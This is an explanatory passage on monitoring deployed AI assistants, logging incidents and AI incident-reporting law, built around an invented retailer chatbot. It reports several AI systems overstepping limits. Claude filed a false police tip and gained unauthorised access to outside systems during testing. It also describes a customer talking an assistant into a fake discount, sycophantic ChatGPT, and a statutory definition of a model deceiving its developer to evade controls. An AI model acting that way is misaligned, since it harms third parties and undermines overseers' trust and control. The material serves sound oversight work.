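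Using the AI tool was one of many steps in the attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were conventional and that "none of it required a model". Segal saw the attackers' use of the victim's own AI against it as the new element. His company sells security technology and benefits from concern about such attacks, but Binance itself reported that the attackers used the internal tool.

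Monitoring designed for customers would probably work poorly in a case like this. Requests from a compromised computer can look like an employee's ordinary work, and a classifier trained to find abusive language or fraud may have nothing to flag. The deployer is better placed than the developer to notice a problem, because it knows which systems each engineer normally works on and can record every tool action as well as the conversation. Nine days passed between the misuse of the AI tool and the theft, enough time to act on a warning. Reviewing the logs might still not have prevented the theft, since the tool's records may have looked routine.

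Segal also notes that employees who suspect a job interview was fake may be slow to report it, because they would have to admit they were looking for another job. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting such a mistake. The retailer could make the same promise to employees who report pasting customer data into the assistant.

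### Privacy and the review of logs

Customers tell a help assistant where they live, what they bought and sometimes why they can't pay, and few expect an employee to read it. This privacy objection is stronger when misuse is rare, because reviewers then read more innocent exchanges for each case they find. In the invented example, reviewers who read every flagged exchange would read 1,000 innocent ones to find 90 cases of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find even a system like Clio invasive.

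Aggregation works well when the retailer only wants to know what people use the assistant for. It works much less well for misuse, because the retailer has to identify individual accounts to ban them. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the step that removes clusters containing private information, and it can link the results to individual accounts. The reassuring results of the 5,000-conversation audit therefore do not apply to these investigations.

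Researchers also disagree about how private the aggregated results are. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and found that summaries could reveal a targeted person's medical history despite Clio's layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results of its 2026 pilot, and in two weeks they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they studied. The audit is good evidence about that release, but it cannot guarantee privacy in general.

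Differential privacy offers a formal privacy guarantee by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can affect the published result. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chatbot conversations, using only keywords that several conversations share. Because the method hides any one person's contribution, it is unsuitable for finding a lone misuser.

Restricting access addresses the objection more directly. Anthropic allows a few authorised staff to read flagged conversations, in a secure environment. The retailer could also hide the customer's name until a reviewer has found misuse, and record who opened each conversation and why. These measures limit what a curious or careless employee can do with the text, but reviewers still read just as many innocent conversations. To reduce that number, the retailer needs a more specific classifier, or a rule that reviewers open only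 the most serious flags.

Deleting conversations early protects customers' privacy but destroys evidence. The criminals in Anthropic's report used the stolen key for about three weeks, and the Binance intrusion lasted about five months. The customer with the kettle complained after five weeks, so a retailer that deleted everything after 30 days could no longer check what the assistant had said. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of unflagged conversations after a few months and keep only dates and flags for longer, under a code instead of the customer's name. The retailer should keep the text of confirmed cases until the time for an appeal has passed, because a wrongly banned customer may need it to prove the mistake.

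## Incidents, near misses and what a log must record

When a reviewer confirms that an answer was false, or that a customer talked the assistant into a discount, the retailer needs to record it in an incident log. This is an organisation's own record of errors, near misses and incidents, with their causes and remedies. Without one, head office can miss a repeated error. Three store managers might phone about the same nonexistent refund policy, each reaching a different person who treats it as a one-off.

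### Error, near miss, hazard and incident

NIST describes an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly contributes to" harm. The harm may be:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
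- damage to property, communities or the environment.

This wording derives from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) covers hazards as well as incidents, and aims to clarify the terms "without being overly prescriptive". The retailer therefore has to write its own working rules, which might look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
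|---|---|---|
| Error | The system gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, whatever follows | The assistant says 60 days when the policy is 30 |
| Hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | An outdated help page that the assistant can still retrieve |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but was caught or happened to cause none | An employee spots the wrong deadline in a draft and corrects it before sending |
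| Incident | An event in which the system's development, use or malfunction contributes to harm | A customer relies on the wrong deadline and loses the price of a kettle |

An event can be an incident even if the system only contributed to the harm. In the kettle case, the store clerk applies the policy correctly by refusing the return, and the customer may have ignored a notice on the receipt. The case is still an incident if the retailer treats the lost money as harm to property, and its rules should state whether it does.

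NIST staff have since proposed a different division. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the agency's May workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that results from misuse or malfunction. It lists hallucinations as a malfunction and prompt injection as an attack. The customer's claim that a manager approved 40% off would therefore fall under cybersecurity, although it is misuse under the retailer's policy. The log should let a reviewer record both classifications.

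Attacks and malfunctions also have different thresholds. An attack counts if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information, while a malfunction counts only if it caused harm. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST's recommendations on misuse and malfunction may concentrate on national security and public safety, in which case they may offer little to a retailer with a refund problem.

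### Four hard cases

The assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return deadline is 60 days, but the customer returns the kettle after a week anyway. The error happened to cause no harm, so it fits the definition of a near miss. But the retailer can't tell from the conversation when the customer returned the kettle, and in the invented example the assistant gives 20,000 false answers a month, too many to investigate individually. The retailer should open one log entry per cause, attach the false answers it finds, and allow "unknown" as an outcome.

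Suppose the assistant tells 50,000 customers that delivery costs $2 less than it does. Each customer would probably not mind much, and a reviewer who looks at one complaint will rate it trivial, but together the customers pay $100,000 more than they expected. Because the definition includes a "series of events", the retailer can treat this as a single incident and base its severity on the total.

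Blocked misuse is harder to classify. If the assistant refuses a request for a phishing message, the safeguard has worked as intended. Refusals belong in the counts of attempted misuse, because logging each one as a near miss would make other entries hard to find. If the assistant confirms the 40% discount and the checkout then rejects it, the log should record a near miss. One safeguard failed, and the next trick may not have to pass through the checkout.

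Some harm appears only when somebody compares many conversations. The assistant might offer a goodwill voucher to 12% of complaining customers who write fluently and to 4% of those who make language mistakes. Each reply would look defensible on its own, and no customer would see what others received, so complaints are unlikely to expose the difference. NIST gives systemic discrimination as its example of an incident that occurs in aggregate. The log must therefore accept entries that begin with an analysis instead of a complaint. The retailer could record the difference as a hazard while an analyst checks whether order values or the type of complaint explain it, and reclassify it if they don't.

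### From intake to closure

An entry starts when somebody sends in a thumbs-down, a call note, a classifier's flag or a reviewer's finding. The form should take a minute to complete, and reporters shouldn't be asked to name a cause. Whoever receives the form checks for an existing entry about the same problem.

Triage then decides what cannot wait. A simple scale is enough:

| Level | Test | First response | Example |
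|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger to life or health, or a large loss that is still growing | Immediately, at any hour | The assistant says a recalled kettle is safe |
| 2 | Several people lose money or privacy | The same day | The assistant invents a refund policy |
| 3 | One person suffers a small, reversible loss | Within a week | The assistant gives one customer the wrong collection point |
| 4 | No harm, and little prospect of any | In a monthly batch | The assistant misstates the year the shop opened |

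*The scale and examples are invented.*

A near miss should be rated by the harm it could plausibly have caused. If an employee catches a draft that calls the recalled kettle safe, level 4 is too low. NIST also asks organisations to verify that the people who monitor reported issues can evaluate the system's performance and escalate problems promptly. An outsourced call centre with no access to the help pages would not meet that standard.

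The next step is to preserve evidence, because correcting a help page or restoring an old system prompt can destroy the only copy of what the assistant used. Before making such fixes, the retailer should suspend automatic deletion and save a record of any actions the assistant took, along with the conversation and its sources if the feedback report didn't already preserve them. Asking the assistant the same question again is no substitute, since its answers vary. If people are in danger, the retailer should contain the problem first, even if that means losing evidence.

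Containment stops the harm but may not fix the fault. The retailer can route questions about returns to staff, restore the previous prompt or switch the assistant off. Once the harm has stopped, it has time to find the cause, which may lie in several places at once, and choose a remedy.

The retailer needs to tell people who received the false answer what was wrong, what is true and what it will do for them. If the fault appears to be in the model, the retailer also needs to tell the developer. Some incidents also trigger legal reporting duties, which have their own thresholds.

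Someone who did not make the repair should test newly generated answers before anyone closes the log entry. NIST separately recommends after-action assessments to check whether people followed the response procedures and whether those procedures worked.

### One completed entry

In this invented case, the assistant offers a refund policy that the retailer has never had:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
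| Number and owner | 041; head of customer service |
| Type | Incident; confabulation |
| What happened | The assistant told customers they could return any opened appliance within 90 days for a full refund. The policy allows 30 days, unopened |
| Dates | False answers began 3 November 2026; first report 12 November; entry opened and problem contained 16 November |
| Original feedback | F-20817, a thumbs-down with the comment that a store had refused the return; linked to the answer of 4 November |
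| System version | 57, live from 3 November; the change record identifies its model, system prompt and help pages |
| Evidence | 412 conversations with retrieved passages; deletion suspended |
| People affected | At least 412 received the answer; 38 tried to return goods; stores refused 31, at a cost to them of $1,240 |
| Severity | Level 2 |
| Containment | Staff took over returns questions; engineers restored the previous prompt |
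| Cause | Search fetched the mattress page, which offers a 90-night trial. The new prompt told the assistant to answer without asking which product the customer meant |
| Why monitoring missed it | Too rare for the monthly random sample; the comment waited four days for a reader |
| Remedy | Search now filters by product type; 40 new test questions about returns; live 20 November |
| Notice | Emails to the 380 customers with known addresses, a notice on the help page, and refunds for the 31 |
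| Closure check | 30 November: a second reviewer read 300 random answers about appliance returns since the remedy and found no false guarantee |

*All details are invented.*

The separate dates show where the delays occurred. The false answers continued for 13 days, nine before anyone reported them and four while the comment sat in a queue. At about 32 a day, roughly 127 of the 412 false answers came in those last four days. Reading comments daily would have prevented these, but a faster engineering team would have made hardly any difference.

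The field for missed detection is easy to leave out. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) asked about missed detection in incidents at Microsoft, along with the root cause, the steps that restored service, what delayed those steps, what automation could help, and the lessons learned. Sample size partly explains the retailer's missed detection. With 412 such answers among 1,000,000, a random sample of 500 has only about a 19% chance of containing at least one.

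The 300 clean answers in the closure check are strong evidence of improvement, because assistants had given the false guarantee in about 5% of roughly 8,000 answers about appliance returns. By the rule of three, however, the rate could still be as high as 1%. The count of 412 false guarantees is a minimum, because the search may have missed unusual wordings.

Linking the entry to a version lets the retailer check what else changed on 3 November. If an entry records only that "the chatbot" gave a wrong answer, nobody can later link that answer to a version. NIST says that change management records, version history and metadata can help people who respond to incidents.

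### AI-written notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

A very large reporting system can still contain no reports about AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), covered two general-purpose tools that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff paste in clinical details with an instruction, or prompt, and can copy the output into a patient's record.

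Two employees had built an application for sharing prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classed 79 (59%) as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so 59% is not the clinical share of all use, which the department had no way to measure. An online forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, which indicates interest in the tools but not how many people used them for patients.

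The department's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors, close calls and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none, but the reports could still include incidents involving AI. The form had no AI category, and the AI lead at the National Center for Patient Safety explained that a safety manager may file a case under the patient's outcome without identifying the tool's role. The center had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes, but no formal decision had been made.

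Even a perfect form would not have been enough, because nothing in a patient's record showed that AI had written a note. A doctor who finds an invented allergy, for example, may assume that a colleague mistyped. Staff also could not search for other AI-written notes with the same fault. The inspectors concluded that the department could not readily detect patterns, investigate AI-related events or improve the prompts. They did not establish that the tools had injured anyone. To illustrate the risk, they cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. Of those hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

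VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That position had some support in a White House budget office memorandum, which had told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that, after an earlier warning from the inspectors, a VA official told reporters that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make care decisions.

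The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links, while these tools compose new text, such as a record entry drafted from a transcript. They also pointed out that the department classed Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact" and required testing, monitoring and human oversight for it, yet most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job without those safeguards. The inspectors have the better argument, because a clinician's final say protects the patient only when the clinician notices the error, and it doesn't help the department find the same error in other records.

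That earlier warning was VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January memorandum about the Veterans Health Administration, the department's health service. It reported that the service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. In June the inspectors made three recommendations:

1. Review current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
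2. Evaluate whether safeguards for high-impact tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chat tools.
3. Build the monitoring of AI-related risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to identify and report AI-related events.

The department agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target date for all three. It plans guidance on testing and monitoring, an AI category in the reporting system, and training that encourages staff to report. The category will help only with errors that somebody traces to AI, so the department also needs labels on the notes. VA OIG used Copilot Chat with structured prompts in its own review, and its team checked the output against the source material.

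### What Microsoft's incident records reveal

A mature log lets a company compare incidents across services and study their causes and repairs. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's records of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which other companies rent models. They compared hundreds of thousands of these incidents with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. To study symptoms, causes and repairs, they read the records of a smaller set of severe incidents that had detailed explanations.

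| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that software detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People such as customers and engineers found a far larger share of the AI incidents. One reason was that the services were immature, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Many of their automatic monitors were also adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Incidents reported by people took longer to mitigate than those detected by software, and more often went to the wrong team first.

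In the severe cases, the main symptoms were slow or failing services (49.8%), failed deployments (35.7%) and invalid output (14.5%). Invalid output includes poor-quality responses (10.7% of all severe cases) and faulty content filters (3.8%), which let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. Confabulation would fall under poor-quality responses, but the 10.7% does not show how often models confabulate, because it is a share of recorded severe incidents and an isolated false answer would rarely have become one.

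The causes of severe incidents show why it is risky to blame the model too quickly. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2% of these incidents, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use of the service for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. A faulty processor could make a model produce gibberish. The researchers found that one symptom could have several causes, so a log entry that records "hallucination" as both symptom and cause does not explain the incident.

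Engineers repaired only 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing code, although bugs had caused nearly three times as many. They more often improvised a fix (22.4%) or returned to an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of incidents ended without intervention. Improvised fixes and rollbacks are sensible ways to restore a service quickly, but they can leave the bug in place, so the retailer's log has separate fields for containment and remedy.

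By the table's figures, AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate on average, though the paper also gives a ratio of 1.83. The gap held for every type of repair and level of severity, so a different mix of repairs cannot explain all of it. Microsoft withheld the actual times and counts, so the retailer can't use the study to set a target in hours. The researchers measured how well their labels agreed over several rounds and reported the best round, so the kappas of about 0.9 probably overstate the agreement.

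A newer study reports a higher detection rate, at least for technical failures. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft model-serving platform between April and June 2025 and found that software had detected about 74%, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study. The two studies cover different services and levels of severity, so the difference does not show that detection improved. About 60% of the newer incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and many of those were timeouts. About 74% of all 156 incidents produced HTTP error 500, the code for an internal server error.

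A dashboard that counts error codes can catch an outage within minutes, but it will normally miss a confabulated refund policy, because the customer receives that answer with a success code. Ordinary bugs can be missed in the same way. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference engines, of which more than 35% caused no crash and instead produced wrong output or made the system hang. The retailer can borrow Microsoft's methods of triage and repair, but it still needs people or automated judges to check the content of the answers.

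### Delay between event and detection

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It had been told to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it filled in a form indicating that it might have information (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

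The case arose during Anthropic's own testing or internal work, not a customer's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers such behaviour, including cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Under the retailer's definitions, the tip was a near miss, since it could have wasted investigators' time or distressed a family. The police site's spam marking stopped it, not an Anthropic safeguard.

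The 81 days cover the time Anthropic took to discover the event and the time it then took to tell the police. These delays need different remedies, so a log should record when an event happened, when somebody detected it, and when the affected people heard about it.

A search of old records can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing records for METR, it noticed that the search had overlooked some transcripts, and in these it found a fourth incident from January.

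Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but four are too few to establish its sensitivity. The January incident was found only because the transcripts still existed seven months later. The retailer might have deleted the text by then under the compromise suggested earlier for unflagged conversations.

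Fast containment can obscure how slowly an incident was discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access route had already been open for several weeks. A manager who sees only the 90-minute figure will invest in the wrong part of the process, because the delay was in discovery.

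### Blame-free reporting and accountability

Employees know about many errors that customers never see, such as false drafts they corrected. The promise suggested earlier not to punish employees who report pasting customer data into the assistant could cover these errors too. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI similarly call for voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events in guidance cited by VA OIG. The department plans to penalize inappropriate use of generative AI, but it also wants staff to report more AI-related events, and some of those reports will involve uses that the new rules forbid.

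There is a good case for penalties. The contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key knew they were exceeding their assignment, and a promise never to punish anyone would have protected them. Customers who lose money also deserve an answer from somebody who can put things right, and blaming the system is a poor answer if a manager had ignored three earlier log entries about the same fault.

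The retailer can meet most of both demands by protecting people who report incidents without excusing everything they report. Nobody would be disciplined for an honest mistake that they reported promptly. Theft, deliberate harm and concealment would remain punishable, and the policy should say so in advance. Reports should be confidential, with the reporter's name known only to the investigator, because the investigator can't ask an anonymous reporter which draft was wrong. Each log entry would still name someone responsible for completing the remedy on time.

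If a manager's bonus depends on a low number of incidents, the easiest way to earn it is to log fewer incidents. It is safer to judge managers on how quickly they contain problems and how many closed entries reopen.

The retailer can also measure whether its promise works. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of the assistant's drafts for staff and find 50 false ones, five of which employees had reported. If employees have reported 20 of 50 false drafts in a similar sample six months after the promise, reporting has probably improved. The log will also have more entries, even if the drafts are as accurate as before.

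## Public incident databases and legal duties to report

An incident log helps only the organisation that keeps it. If another shop's assistant invents the same refund policy, the retailer will normally hear of it only if a journalist writes about it, a court rules on it, or a law requires someone to report it. Few ordinary cases of confabulation or misuse become known in any of these ways.

### Databases built from news reports

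*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known public incident databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors file all the reports about one event under one incident number. The OECD's monitor automatically collects AI-related headlines from around the world, and covers hazards as well as incidents. MIT's tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and tags them with categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of the ways AI can cause harm. A rise in fraud that appears in both the AI Incident Database and MIT's tracker is therefore only one piece of evidence.

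The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research group at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news stories and other public reports. This makes their totals easy to misread. When Dai and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database, its newest entry was Incident 1075, about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The database counts a police force's use of a system as one entry, just as it might count a single wrong answer.

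The total also rises and falls with press coverage. Suppose AI causes 400 harmful incidents in one year and newspapers cover 5% of them, so a database gains 20 entries. The next year there are 300 incidents, but newspapers cover 10% because AI has become a bigger story, so the database gains 30. Its yearly count rose by half even though the number of incidents fell by a quarter. Even complete coverage would not show how often use of AI leads to harm, because the databases don't record how often people used the systems.

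Newspapers seldom report a chatbot error that costs one customer a small amount. One exception was in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a small sum to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The case made news because the passenger took the airline to the tribunal and won. Other passengers may have received the same wrong answer and paid the higher fare without complaint.

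*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including discovering new risks and pricing insurance. News-based databases work well for discovering risks. The retailer could read every entry about shop chatbots in an afternoon and turn each into a test question. These databases are less useful for pricing insurance, because an insurer needs to know how often such errors happen and what they usually cost, and newspapers tend to report the unusual ones.

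### Fabricated citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material fabricated by generative AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. In an early example from New York in 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

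Courts are unusually good at exposing confabulation because the opposing side has a strong motive to look up every citation, a law library can settle whether a case exists, and the judge's decision leaves a public record. A shopper who asks about a kettle has no opponent checking the answer, which is one reason lawyers' errors are much more visible than shops'. The database is therefore not enough to conclude that lawyers are especially careless with AI, or that models are especially bad at law.

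The database still doesn't show how often AI-drafted filings contain fabrications. It leaves out those that a lawyer removed before filing, that the other side missed, or that never came up because the parties settled, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. If judges began to run every brief through citation-checking software, the database would grow even if lawyers had become more careful. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove, because anyone can establish that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a brief has misread a real one takes a lawyer's judgement.

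A court could estimate what share of its filings contain false citations by drawing a random sample and looking up every citation. This wouldn't show how often the models invent citations, because lawyers catch some before filing. Software can also check citations, and the retailer's software could similarly compare every discount the assistant promises with the list of current offers.

### How small reports can add up

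Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which uses cases too small for a newspaper or a court. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern, because a single report may be a misunderstanding but many similar ones suggest a fault in the system.

In another invented example, the retailer receives 200 reports of wrong return deadlines in three months. Customers who collect their orders from lockers account for 5% of conversations, so about ten of the reports should come from them, but 24 do. If locker customers had no special problem and reports arrived independently, the chance of 24 or more would be about 1 in 14,000. No single report would have suggested that lockers mattered, but together the reports give the retailer a good reason to check its help page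 on locker returns.

The calculation assumes that all customers report errors equally readily. If the locker's screen prompts users for feedback, they might report errors 2.6 times as readily as other customers, and that alone would produce about 24 reports in 200. To account for this, analysts using an earlier method from Dai's group state in advance how far reporting rates may differ between groups. They also use a sequential test, which limits the risk of a false alarm even though they check reports as they arrive.

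The model for public AI incident databases is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Its analysts look for vaccines and side effects that appear together in reports more often than expected, and they do not treat a single report as proof. Early in the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

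Incident reporting works better for vaccines than for chatbots. Health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received, and a vaccine's formula rarely changes from week to week. An outside group collecting complaints about a retailer's chatbot would not know how many answers it gave or when someone last edited its system prompt. Aviation, where pilots and others have long reported safety problems to a central system, has a different advantage. Pilots can recognize a problem because they know what a normal landing looks like, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a return policy may not notice a wrong answer because they don't know the policy.

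Collecting reports is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a public complaints database and forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the data, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. They attribute this to the focus on settling complaints one at a time.

Social media can bring together reports of a fault, although it isn't designed to. When OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, users posted and shared examples, and the company withdrew that version about a week later. But the examples were funny or shocking, and the fault affected almost everyone. Reports of users developing "spiritual delusions" during long conversations appeared on Reddit at about the same time and brought no comparable response, perhaps partly because they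 read as individual stories. A report that a chatbot gave a customer the wrong return deadline is even less likely to spread.

How well a reporting system works depends heavily on who runs it. A developer can see its own usage data and fix the fault, but may also hide the findings. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it sees only what people report, and many such projects close when their grants end. A deployer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' notes about an AI scribe's mistakes, can warn its staff and press the supplier for a repair. Any of them may receive too few reports, or many false ones from people with a grudge. Dai and colleagues found no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the evidence that it would work comes almost entirely from other fields.

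### EU duties for high-risk systems

Laws can require reports that nobody would make voluntarily, but they mostly apply to severe harm. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's help assistant is not normally high-risk, but if the retailer also bought an AI system to summarise and rank job applications, that system probably would be.

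According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer, as the deployer, would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it identified a serious incident, it would have to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A retailer that deleted these logs after three months to protect applicants' privacy would break the law.

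Most of the remaining duties fall on the provider. Article 72 requires it to run a monitoring system, based on a written plan, after the product goes on sale. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to either national authorities or the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, notes that the provider may submit an incomplete report and complete it later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever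 is higher. The retailer may have these duties too, because a company that puts a system into service under its own name can itself be the provider.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
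- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose the ranking system invents a criminal conviction for one applicant, who then doesn't get an interview. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts misclassifications and large drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, a breach of rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. One applicant would probably not be enough, but if the system did the same to hundreds of applicants with foreign names, the provider would have to report it. Telling the two cases apart would require examining many applications together, so the threshold makes the deployer's own monitoring more important.

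In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, together with Article 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers little or nothing until the definition applies.

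Systems in service before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that wants to rely on this exemption will need dated records of what it changed. The amendment also replaced the compulsory monitoring template planned under Article 72 with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

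One new rule does apply to ordinary systems. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended such use, as long as the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. A company that offers an image generator therefore needs a way for victims to complain and someone to act on their complaints, though this rule doesn't require it to report each case to a regulator.

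### EU duties for model developers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). These duties apply whether or not a customer uses the model in a high-risk system. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

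The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may choose to sign, replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. After learning of an incident, a developer that has signed must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also asks developers to look for incidents in media reports and public databases, and to tell deployers and users how to report one. If the retailer found that the model had told a customer to mix dangerous cleaning products, it could use this reporting channel to warn the developer.

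An isolated confabulation that costs somebody $40 is far below the EU's reporting threshold. Most misuse is also below it, unless it contributes to an injury, a large loss or a similarly serious harm. Developers and deployers do not have to tell the EU how many of these lesser cases they find, so the reports will not show whether a model confabulates more often than its predecessor.

### State and federal rules in the United States

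Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that "no single federal law" deals specifically with companies that develop highly capable AI, but older laws cover some events. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its system.

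California's SB 53 is aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, without permission, and death or injury results.
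- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

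New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

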